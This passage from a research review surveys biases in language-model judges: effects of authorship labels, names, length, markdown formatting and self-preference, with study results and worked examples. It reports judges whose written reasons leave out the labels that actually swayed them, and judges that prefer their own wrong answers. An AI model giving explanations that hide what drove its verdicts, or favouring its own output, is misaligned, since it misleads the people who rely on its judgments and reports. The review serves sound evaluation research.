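|---|---|---|---|
| Educated, not uneducated | 14 to 51 | 8 to 74 | 1.5–76% |
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | 13 to 37 | 9 to 71 | 0–57% |
| Human, not language model | 6 to 21 | 7 to 45 | 0–2% |
| Old author, not young | 7 to 21 | 7 to 31 | 0–8% |
| Black author, not White | −3 to 5 | 0 to 8 | 0–46% |
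| Male author, not female | −5 to 4 | −6 to 2 | 0% |

The ranges cover the six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. Every judge favoured educated, recent, human and older authors on both kinds of text. Gender and ethnicity had little effect, and with only 100 pairs, shifts of a few points could easily be due to chance. On factual answers, GPT-4o also favoured "expert" over "unknown source" by 18 points, but "human" over "unknown source" by only 7.

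The judges rarely mentioned these influences in their stated reasons. Gemma 3 27B shifted by 45 points toward stories with a human label but mentioned the label in just 1.5% of its reasons. On factual answers, four of the six judges never mentioned the date, although it shifted their choices by 13 to 37 points. The other two mentioned it about half the time and were influenced just as much.

Judges' explanations can also include details that had little effect on their choices. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on factual answers, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. Someone who checked for bias by reading the judges' explanations would have worried about ethnicity and missed the preference for human authors.

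Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that labels have more influence on stories, where quality is more subjective. The human label did have a larger effect on stories for all six judges, but dates had a smaller effect on stories for five of the six. This may be because a date is relevant to a factual answer. An explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't verify the facts might sensibly take that into account, though it would have to overlook that the answers came from Reddit, which did not exist in 1950. This reasoning does not justify preferring stories attributed to educated authors.

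People are also influenced by such labels, though perhaps less than models are. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. For 30 of these, they paired the published English translation with a version by GPT-4 and asked 556 people and 13 models which passage matched the style better. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% when the passages were correctly labeled as human or AI, and 64.1% when the labels were swapped. People chose it 55.3%, 47.8% and 61.5% of the time. Swapping the labels therefore raised GPT-4's share by 34.3 points among models and 13.7 points among people.

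The models showed a bias of similar size when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" instead of naming Queneau and GPT-4, as the original labels did, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions and showed a bias of 25.8 points.

The named source of a text can affect a judge's score more than the true source. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated selections of story ideas from 1 to 7. All ten gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's, by about 0.4 points on average. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. This bias is separate from any preference judges have for their own work when it is unlabelled.

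The most recent judges are less biased on average but still react to labels on particular documents. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing of four unpublished documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, from a plain "Document.md" to versions ending in "from_Sergey", "from_Chen", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" or "from_Gemini". Each judge rated every combination of document and filename 152 times. Compared with "Sergey" or no name, a model's name in the filename lowered the average score given by GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.09 points and by Gemini by 0.20, but raised the average given by Claude by 0.12.

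The averages hide larger effects in different directions. Gemini gave "Chen" only 0.05 points less than "Sergey" overall, but it gave "Chen" 0.35 less on a book excerpt and 0.24 more on an exam answer. Claude added 0.77 points to an article about junior chess when the filename named a rival model. Claude's average scores for the four documents were only 1.9 points apart, so a label could change how a document ranked against a close competitor. A test that averaged over many documents might show almost no bias, even though individual authors gained or lost a good deal.

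Popov then repeated the experiment with 90 texts written by models. All three judges now scored files with human names slightly higher than files with models' names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. About 63% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, but only 18% was for Claude, so the effect of a label on Claude's scores depended mostly on the text.

The way the label reaches the judge also matters. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. Claude gave the exam answer 3.56 without a name and 4.25 with its own name. In a small follow-up that uploaded the files directly, it gave 4.77 without a name and 4.49 with its own, so the name lowered the score instead of raising it. This was only one document and one judge, but it suggests that a bias measured in one piece of software may not hold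 in another.

### Renamed characters and places

It is easy to hide the author's name or the filename, but much harder to hide a famous story, because the characters' names can identify it. The most striking figures on this come from VoiceWriter's *What the judges actually measure* (2026), the calibration record of a project that generates prose in the style of particular authors. The record is unsigned, covers a single project and gives few sample sizes, so its numbers are better treated as leads than as established results.

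VoiceWriter showed each judge about eight unlabelled passages by one author, followed by a new passage. The judge rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the same person had written them all. The table shows the scores for passages compared with the work of the Chinese novelist Ma Boyong.

| Passage | Names kept | Names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ma, *The Longest Day in Chang'an* | 6.62 | 1.62 |
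| AI imitation of the same book | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Ma, a well-known novel set in the Three Kingdoms period | 6.52 | 3.0 |
| Ma, little-known works | 1.0–1.4 | not given |
| A different author | 0.97 | not given |
| Flat prose containing real names | 0.5 | not given |

VoiceWriter's explanation is that the judges used the names to recognise a book from their training data, then reported that recognition as confidence about the author's style. Without the names, they could no longer recognise the book.

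The fall from 6.62 to 1.62 doesn't show this on its own, since swapping the names in a historical novel might simply damage the prose. The AI imitation kept the names, which avoided that damage. It scored as high as Ma's own writing, so a high score isn't good evidence that Ma wrote the passage. Its score also fell sharply when its names changed. The flat prose shows that names alone don't earn a high score; the passage also has to resemble the book.

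Ma's little-known works may be the most useful control, because they scored very low even though no names were changed, as expected if the judges needed to recognise the text. But Ma may write differently in those books, and VoiceWriter doesn't compare their style with that of the famous ones.

The judges did much better with Eric Flint, an American novelist. His passages still scored 5.2 to 6.4 after a name swap, while imitations scored 3.1 to 3.3. In a later test, four models scored renamed passages by Flint above imitations by 1.93 to 6.41 points. For Ma, the difference was −0.32 with Claude Opus 4.8, 0.40 with GPT-5.5 and 1.71 with Gemini. VoiceWriter treats the 1.71 as noise but Opus's 1.93 for Flint as a sign that Opus can recognize his style. Without error margins, that distinction is hard to justify because the two numbers are so close. Still, all three models did better on Flint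 than on Ma.

VoiceWriter attributes the contrast to language. Its judges rejected strong imitations of English, German and French essayists but accepted one of a Chinese science writer. That makes two Chinese authors in all, and Chinese was the only non-European language tested.

Other researchers have found that models depend on characters' names in tasks other than judging. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) renamed the characters in 170 scenes but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. Four of the five models tested then did worse on questions about the scenes, by 3.54 to 9.74 percentage points. The drop is consistent with models recognizing the characters by name, but a name can help a reader in other ways.

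*CineSubBench* (2026) tests how well models understand films from their subtitles. Changing the main characters' names lowered all five models' scores on a storytelling task, though the drop was clear for only two of them. The researchers note that a new name may differ from the old one in gender, culture, frequency and familiarity at once, so they can't tell which of these mattered.

Changing the names in VoiceWriter lowered the scores, so the result gives no reason to think that a writer could raise a score by renaming the characters. The judges also had to identify who wrote a passage, not rate its quality. Recognising a famous text might raise a judge's quality ratings just as much, but VoiceWriter did not test that.

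### A contest between new names and a real improvement

The experiments so far show that names can affect a verdict, but not whether a judge would prefer a story with new names to one with better writing. No published study appears to have made this comparison directly.

Two papers come fairly close to testing what happens when only the names change. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) compares strong research ideas in plain language with weak ones in persuasive language and measures how often a judge chooses the strong idea. This kind of comparison is suitable, but it tests style rather than names. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), three readers compared 44 pairs of stories, most of them produced with different methods of choosing names, and showed few clear preferences. However, the stories differed in more than their names, and the readers were people rather than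 language models.

A direct test would need the original of each text and two altered versions. In one, only the names change, and the replacements match the old names in gender, culture and length. In the other, an editor fixes one real weakness, such as an ending that contradicts an earlier scene, but keeps the names and approximate length. People judge which version is better, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A panel ranks all three without knowing which is which and may declare ties.

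Suppose five readers rank the versions of 200 stories, and at least four of them prefer the revised version to the renamed one in 150 cases. Only these 150 count, since the right answer is unclear for the rest. The judge then compares the renamed and revised versions twice, in both orders. It picks the revised version both times in 90 cases and the renamed version both times in 30, and its choice depends on the order in the other 30. It therefore chose new names over a real improvement in 30 of 150 cases, or 20%. With this many stories, the margin of error puts the rate between about 14% and 27%.

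We can't tell from the 20% alone why the judge went wrong. It may favor the new names, or it may miss the improvement and choose for some unrelated reason. To find out which, we should also have the judge compare the original with the revised version, since those two have the same names. The table shows three imaginary judges.

| Judge | Prefers renamed to revised | Prefers original to revised | Likely explanation |
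|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 150 (20%) | 29 of 150 (19%) | Often misses the improvement; names hardly matter |
| B | 30 of 150 (20%) | 6 of 150 (4%) | Notices the improvement but is drawn to the new names |
| C | 6 of 150 (4%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | Often misses the improvement but is put off by the new names |

Judge C looks best in the main contest, but it often picks the revised story only because that story keeps the old names. A fourth version with both the revision and the new names would reveal this bias, because Judge C would often prefer the unimproved original. If VoiceWriter's judges reacted to quality as they did to authorship, they would show the same bias on famous books.

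The same test would be cheaper for code, because running the programs can replace the human panel. The three versions would be a faulty program, the same program with new variable names, and a repaired program with the old names. Moon and colleagues' data allow a rough guess at the result. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 20.3% of the correct Python programs. It accepted 36.5% of the wrong ones with their original names and 48.2% after renaming. If its verdicts on the two programs for each task were independent, it would reject the correct program and accept the wrong one in about 7.4% of tasks with the original names and 9.8% with the wrong program renamed. The verdicts are probably related, since some tasks are harder than others. The correct and wrong programs were also separate submissions, so they may differ in many ways besides the bug.

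## Length, formatting and familiar wording

A tester can usually be confident that swapping one name for another doesn't change the quality of the work. Length, formatting and wording are harder to isolate because changing them can also change the quality. A longer answer may hold more useful detail, a list may be easier to read, and a paraphrase may lose some of the meaning.

### How testers isolate each feature

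To test for length bias, researchers pad an answer with text that adds nothing. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words, and GPT-4 preferred the padded versions much less often than the other judges did. But a judge that passes this test may be biased toward short answers. To rule this out, a tester can also cut a good answer short, so that the longer version is better. A judge that tracks quality will prefer the uncut answer and give no credit for padding. A judge biased toward length will also prefer the uncut answer, so the padding test is still needed to tell the two apart.

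To test for formatting bias, the tester presents the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup most chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. To test for wording bias, the tester replaces a few words with synonyms or has a model paraphrase the whole answer.

### Padding and markdown

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges for length and formatting bias between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded and reformatted pairs of answers, using 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. The short answers averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. Another 25 pairs each contained a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The full answers averaged 485 words. The judges could choose either answer or declare a tie.

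A tie was the right verdict for the padded and reformatted pairs, so Soumik scored bias as the share of pairs in which a judge preferred one kind of answer minus the share in which it preferred the other. A judge that chose the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, chose the shorter in 10 and called 10 ties would score (30 − 10) / 50 = 0.40.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer | Uncut answer chosen over cut one |
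|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers. Claude and GPT-4o did not, and they still recognised the uncut answers, so they weren't simply marking down length. Claude's preference for shorter answers is less certain, because its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50 and the margin of error could be as large as 0.28. The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length.

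Position bias was at most 0.04, far below the markdown scores. However, Soumik measured it by showing each judge two identical answers, which are easy to judge as a tie. The order can still matter when the answers differ.

A preference for markdown might be reasonable if it makes answers easier to read. Soumik and a volunteer each chose the version they would rather read in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so 57% is a rough estimate of human taste. The judges' preference also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but their scores for creative writing were only 0.25 and 0.00. Headings and lists help in some technical answers, so part of the preference there may be justified.

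These scores measure how often a preference decides a verdict, not how strong it is. When two answers have the same content, a judge with even a slight preference for markdown can pick the markdown version nearly every time. When Chen and colleagues had judges grade each sentence separately, harmless edits, including formatting changes, altered only about 5.5% of verdicts. A score of 0.76 therefore means that formatting could decide between two good answers, but not that bullet points would make a much worse answer win.

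### Attempts to reduce the bias

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. The baseline was a plain prompt. Six others each added one thing: a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, a second run with the order swapped, a vote over three runs, or a panel of different models. The last two combined several of these. The cheaper combination used a rubric and reasoning, ran each pair in both orders, and declared a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

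The table shows agreement with human labels for five of the nine. The first figure in each cell is for 400 pairs from MT-Bench. The second is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Both orders | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.0% / 84.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
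| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 65.5% / 82.0% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 71.0% / 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 60.0% / 74.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 67.2% / 58.5% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 69.5% / 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 64.0% / 71.9% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 65.7% / 65.3% |

On MT-Bench, the combination worked best for three judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement, the highest in the study, for about $0.001 per verdict. Claude cost about 15 times as much. The gains for Flash and Claude remain statistically significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons that Soumik made. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remains significant after that correction under one statistical test but not another.

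Some of these gains probably come from extra ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combination. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error, and running both orders lowered the agreement of all five judges. Claude's improvement on MT-Bench must have another source, since the combination cut its share of ties from 24% to 12%.

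A method could also raise a judge's agreement with people while making it more biased. The combination raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but it increased Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length score from −0.12 to 0.14. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to 0.28. Asking for reasoning alone worked better against formatting bias, lowering the markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No method reduced the preference for length across all the judges. Choosing a method by its agreement with MT-Bench could therefore produce a more biased judge, especially as surface features alone can predict about two-thirds of that benchmark's human votes.

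### Why a larger audit found almost no length bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about length in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, and their measure of length bias was below 0.011 for every judge. The 21 included all five of Soumik's judges, so newer models can't explain the difference.

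| Judge | Padded pairs (Soumik) | MT-Bench pairs (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns measure different things. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict for pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Different models wrote those answers, so they usually differ in quality as well as length. A mild preference for length can decide the verdict on a padded pair, where the answers differ only in length, but it will rarely outweigh a real difference in quality.

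A judge can also be biased toward longer answers even when its verdicts show no overall correlation with length. Suppose that in 100 pairs the longer answer is better in 40 and the shorter is better in 60. A judge picks the better answer in 39 of the 40 and in 49 of the 60. It therefore chooses the longer answer 50 times and the shorter 50 times, but 11 of its 12 mistakes favour the longer answer.

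Real benchmarks can be lopsided in this way. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, because its designers overcorrected for length. On such a set, a perfect judge would seem to prefer short answers, and a judge that chose short and long answers equally often might be biased toward long ones.

The audit's figures are also surprisingly close to zero. With 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, but all 21 values are smaller than 0.011. This could happen if the judges gave very similar verdicts, but the calculation is worth rechecking. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from the audit because they used a single prompt template and turned off the models' built-in reasoning.

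The audit is good evidence that length rarely decides verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, but it doesn't show that judges ignore padding. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that wordier versions of the same answer swayed them even more than the order of the answers did.

### Predictable text

One proposed cause of these preferences is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, given the text before it. Perplexity summarises how well the model predicted a whole text:

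perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if every token had a probability of 1/4. A lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable.

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested whether perplexity could replace a judge's written scores. They used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, such as fluency and logical correctness. For criteria about how well a text presents its content, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. It did much worse on some other material, such as a set of conversations, where the correlations were 0.19 for perplexity and 0.43 for a judge with a full rubric.

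This result does not show that judges reward predictable text, because it compares each measure with human ratings, not with the other measure. Two measures that correlate with the same ratings at 0.51 and 0.44 could correlate with each other at anything from about −0.55 to nearly 1. The result does show that people often rate predictable text highly, so a judge that favoured it would be partly right.

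The idea has nevertheless become a popular explanation of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a model's own writing is highly predictable to it, so it judges that writing to be fluent and correct and gives it a higher grade. This is plausible, but a direct test would have to vary predictability while holding quality constant.

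In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the effect of wording. Nine small judges compared summaries written by people with ones written by models, all of about 100 words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers measured how many words and short phrases the two summaries shared. As the overlap fell, eight of the nine judges chose the model's summary more often, even when a model with only a billion parameters had written it. They rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap.

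This fits a preference for machine-like wording, but no humans compared the summaries, so the models' versions may sometimes have been better. Low overlap also means the summaries differ more in content, which gives a judge more reasons to prefer one.

### Judges and their own writing

Self-preference is hard to measure because when a strong model chooses its own answer, that answer may really be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

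Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as the rate at which a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus the rate at which it chose a particular answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and a particular answer by another model in 43.4%, so its self-preference was 0.307.

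Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, at the opposite end from LongCat. Some of the negative scores are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 chose its own answer both times in 0.8% of pairs and a given answer by another model in 10.5%, which suggests that the order of the answers decided most of its verdicts.

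The method also depends on the two scoring models. If both undervalue some quality in Claude's answers, answers they rate as equal are not equal in quality. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, choosing mostly close cases, and their groupings matched the models' on 79.8% of pairs. This agreement is reasonable support for the models' ratings, but they could still be wrong in either direction.

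Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by asking judges to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choosing the answer that won on most of them. This cut the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models with large biases.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied harmful self-preference, their term for a more serious form of the problem, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasoning. Each model then judged its own answers against those of the others. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first.

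A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may just be repeating its original mistake rather than favouring itself, in which case it would choose the same answer whoever had written it. To separate these explanations, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, which changed the wording but not the argument. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and more often chose the other model's correct answer.

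The synonyms might have made the answers slightly worse, so the researchers showed the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. The edits affected these judges' verdicts much less. In a separate check of 500 examples, people rated the original and edited versions as equal in quality. These results are good evidence that some self-preference depends on familiar wording.

A bigger change had the opposite effect. When each judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, the judges chose their own wrong answers more often, even though this should have removed any advantage from familiar wording. Mahbub and Feng suggest that, once the style was the same, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. The paraphrases may also have weakened the other model's reasoning, since the judge that rewrote it had given a different answer.

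They also swapped the explanations, so that each answer came with the other model's reasoning. The three stronger judges chose the correct answer more often when it came with their own explanation, so familiar reasoning could outweigh their earlier choice of answer. Disguising the author's style is not a reliable way to reduce self-preference, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the author will still favour the wrong answer. A judge that answers the question differently would be a better check.

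### What happens inside a judge

Researchers can look for causes more directly by examining a judge's internal activity. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied two small models trained for judging, Themis and Prometheus, using pairs of summaries that were identical except for planted errors, such as a wrong number, a swapped name or a misspelling.

Their main method copies part of the model's internal activity from its reading of the correct summary into its reading of the faulty one. If the rating recovers, that part of the model helped to pass on the effect of the error. The size of the recovery is:

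effect = (patched − faulty) / (correct − faulty)

Suppose a judge rates the correct summary 4.2 and the faulty one 3.0, and the copying raises the faulty summary's rating to 3.9. The effect is (3.9 − 3.0) / (4.2 − 3.0) = 0.75, so the copied part accounts for three-quarters of the drop.

Both models have 32 layers, which process the text one after another. The early layers registered the error at the words that contained it. Around layers 13 to 15, the models passed this information to the end of the prompt, where they would produce the rating. Later layers combined the information, and the rating emerged at about layer 25 or 26. Themis typically gave 2 out of 5 to summaries with swapped names or reversed meanings, but 4 to those with a wrong verb tense.

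These judges evidently can respond to a specific fault and give some weight to its seriousness. But Vasava and Jiang studied only summaries whose rating changed, so their results explain how a judge processes an error it catches but not why judges miss so many others.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added surface cues such as extra explanatory phrases, a claim that the answer had been carefully revised, or a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. In three open models, each type of cue shifted the judge's internal state in a characteristic direction.

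The researchers then changed the judge's internal state directly, using three types of cue that lower scores. Pushing the state in the biased direction made the judge mark down an untouched answer, and pushing it the other way brought the score of a biased answer almost back to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. A direction from a different type of cue had a weaker effect than the matching one but a stronger effect than a random change, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism.

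Xu and colleagues also used these internal signals to predict when a cue would lower a score. Given an affected and an unaffected answer from tests it had not seen, their predictor would identify the affected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. An operator could use these predictions to send doubtful cases to a person, but only for models whose internal state is accessible.

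### Which effects shrink in stronger judges

Stronger judges are generally less susceptible to padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless text to answers from LLMBar. The measured length bias fell from 0.547 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for much stronger models from MiniMax. In Soumik's test, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers more than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

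The penalties for unfavourable cues also tend to shrink. In Xu and colleagues' tests, these cues lowered scores by an average of 0.85 points out of 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. Favourable cues had much smaller effects on all seven judges.

Formatting bias shows no such improvement. Among Soumik's judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker one than Claude or either Gemini model. These judges all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the newest models may differ.

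The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Mahbub and Feng found harmful self-preference mainly in their three larger models. DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately than Llama 4 Scout overall, but less accurately when its own answer was wrong. Its judgments also put its win rate against the other models at 73%, when the true rate was 66%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that more capable models often have a stronger self-preference, but their results by model family don't show a clear trend. Gemma 3's score fell from 0.181 at 12 billion parameters to 0.152 at 27 billion. The Llama models went from almost no preference at 3 billion parameters to −0.151 at 70 billion, so the largest favoured other models' answers the most.

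The two studies' results may differ because they used different tasks. Mahbub and Feng's questions had right and wrong answers, and a strong model that answers wrongly may also rate its own argument for that answer highly. Yang and colleagues mostly used open-ended requests, where a judge has no wrong answer of its own to favor. A stronger judge may therefore be fair about style but still be poor at finding its own errors.

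## Comparing two pieces of nearly equal quality

A judge can rank strong work above weak work and still do no better than chance when choosing between two good drafts. In the invented example below, four students each wrote two drafts of an essay, and a human panel and a judge scored all eight drafts out of 10.

| Student | Panel: draft 1 | Panel: draft 2 | Judge: draft 1 | Judge: draft 2 | Judge's choice of draft |
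|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | Wrong |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Right |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Tie |

The correlation between the panel's scores and the judge's is 0.96. Of the 28 pairs of drafts, 24 are by different students, and the judge orders all 24 correctly. On the other four pairs, where both drafts are by the same student, the judge does no better than chance, so it would not help a student choose which of their own drafts to hand in.

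Language models also judge real work less accurately when the pieces are close in quality. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini rate papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from their abstracts. On 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of quality, its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with the human reviewers' average scores. On all 11,513 submissions, whose scores cluster near the borderline for acceptance, the correlation was 0.20. A single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the other reviewers' scores, so the papers differed in ways that an expert reading the whole paper could find.

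### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a system writes several answers to one prompt and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. For each prompt, GPT-5 scored four answers from 0 to 100. The dataset also included a reference score for each answer, which stood in for the answer's true quality.

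Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts led to better answers than others, but knowing this doesn't help a system choose among four answers to the same prompt. Landesberg therefore subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and correlated what was left. This within-prompt correlation was 0.27, compared with zero in the table of essays.

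To measure what the judge's choices were worth, Landesberg calculated recovery:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best picks − random picks)

Each term is the average reference score of the answers picked in that way. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random picks average 0.7425. If the judge gives the first two the same top score and the system chooses between them at random, its picks average 0.80. Recovery is then (0.80 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425), or about 37%. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one.

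GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One reason for this low accuracy is that it used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. On a smaller set of 500 prompts, scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, since breaking a tie helps only if the small differences between the averages reflect quality.

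Easy cases can hide how poorly a judge separates answers of similar quality. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers.

Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each was better. Ties fell from 59.8% with single scores to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the single scores had tied even though the reference scores differed. The judge now picked a winner in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not show. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included an unhelpful answer, which makes the recovery figures higher than they would be on close pairs alone.

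The benefit of pairwise judging is less clear with more than two answers. In a trial with 40 prompts and four answers to each, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% with single scores and 68.6% when it compared every pair, which took about twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse with comparisons, at 12.3% against 26.2% with single scores on 100 prompts. In a larger analysis, recovery was higher with comparisons (51.3%) than with single scores (20.7%), but almost none of the prompts had a full set of comparisons.

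### Ranking similar models

Benchmarks have the same weakness. Their designers usually show that a judge is reliable by comparing its ranking of many models with a ranking based on human votes. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) repeated this check for eight benchmarks, then kept only the pairs of models whose benchmark scores were close. For most benchmarks, the largest gap allowed was about the size of improvement that recent papers reported. The table gives Kendall's correlation with the human ranking for five of the eight.

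| Benchmark | All pairs of models | Largest gap allowed | Close pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 2 points | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 points | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 points | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 points | 0.076 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 points | 0.349 |

If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.869 means the two rankings agree on about 93% of pairs, and 0.196 means about 60%. Guessing would give 50%. Human votes are also less decisive when two models are close, so the correlation would fall somewhat even for an excellent judge. Still, the 0.869 doesn't show that people would prefer a new model that gains two points on AlpacaEval.

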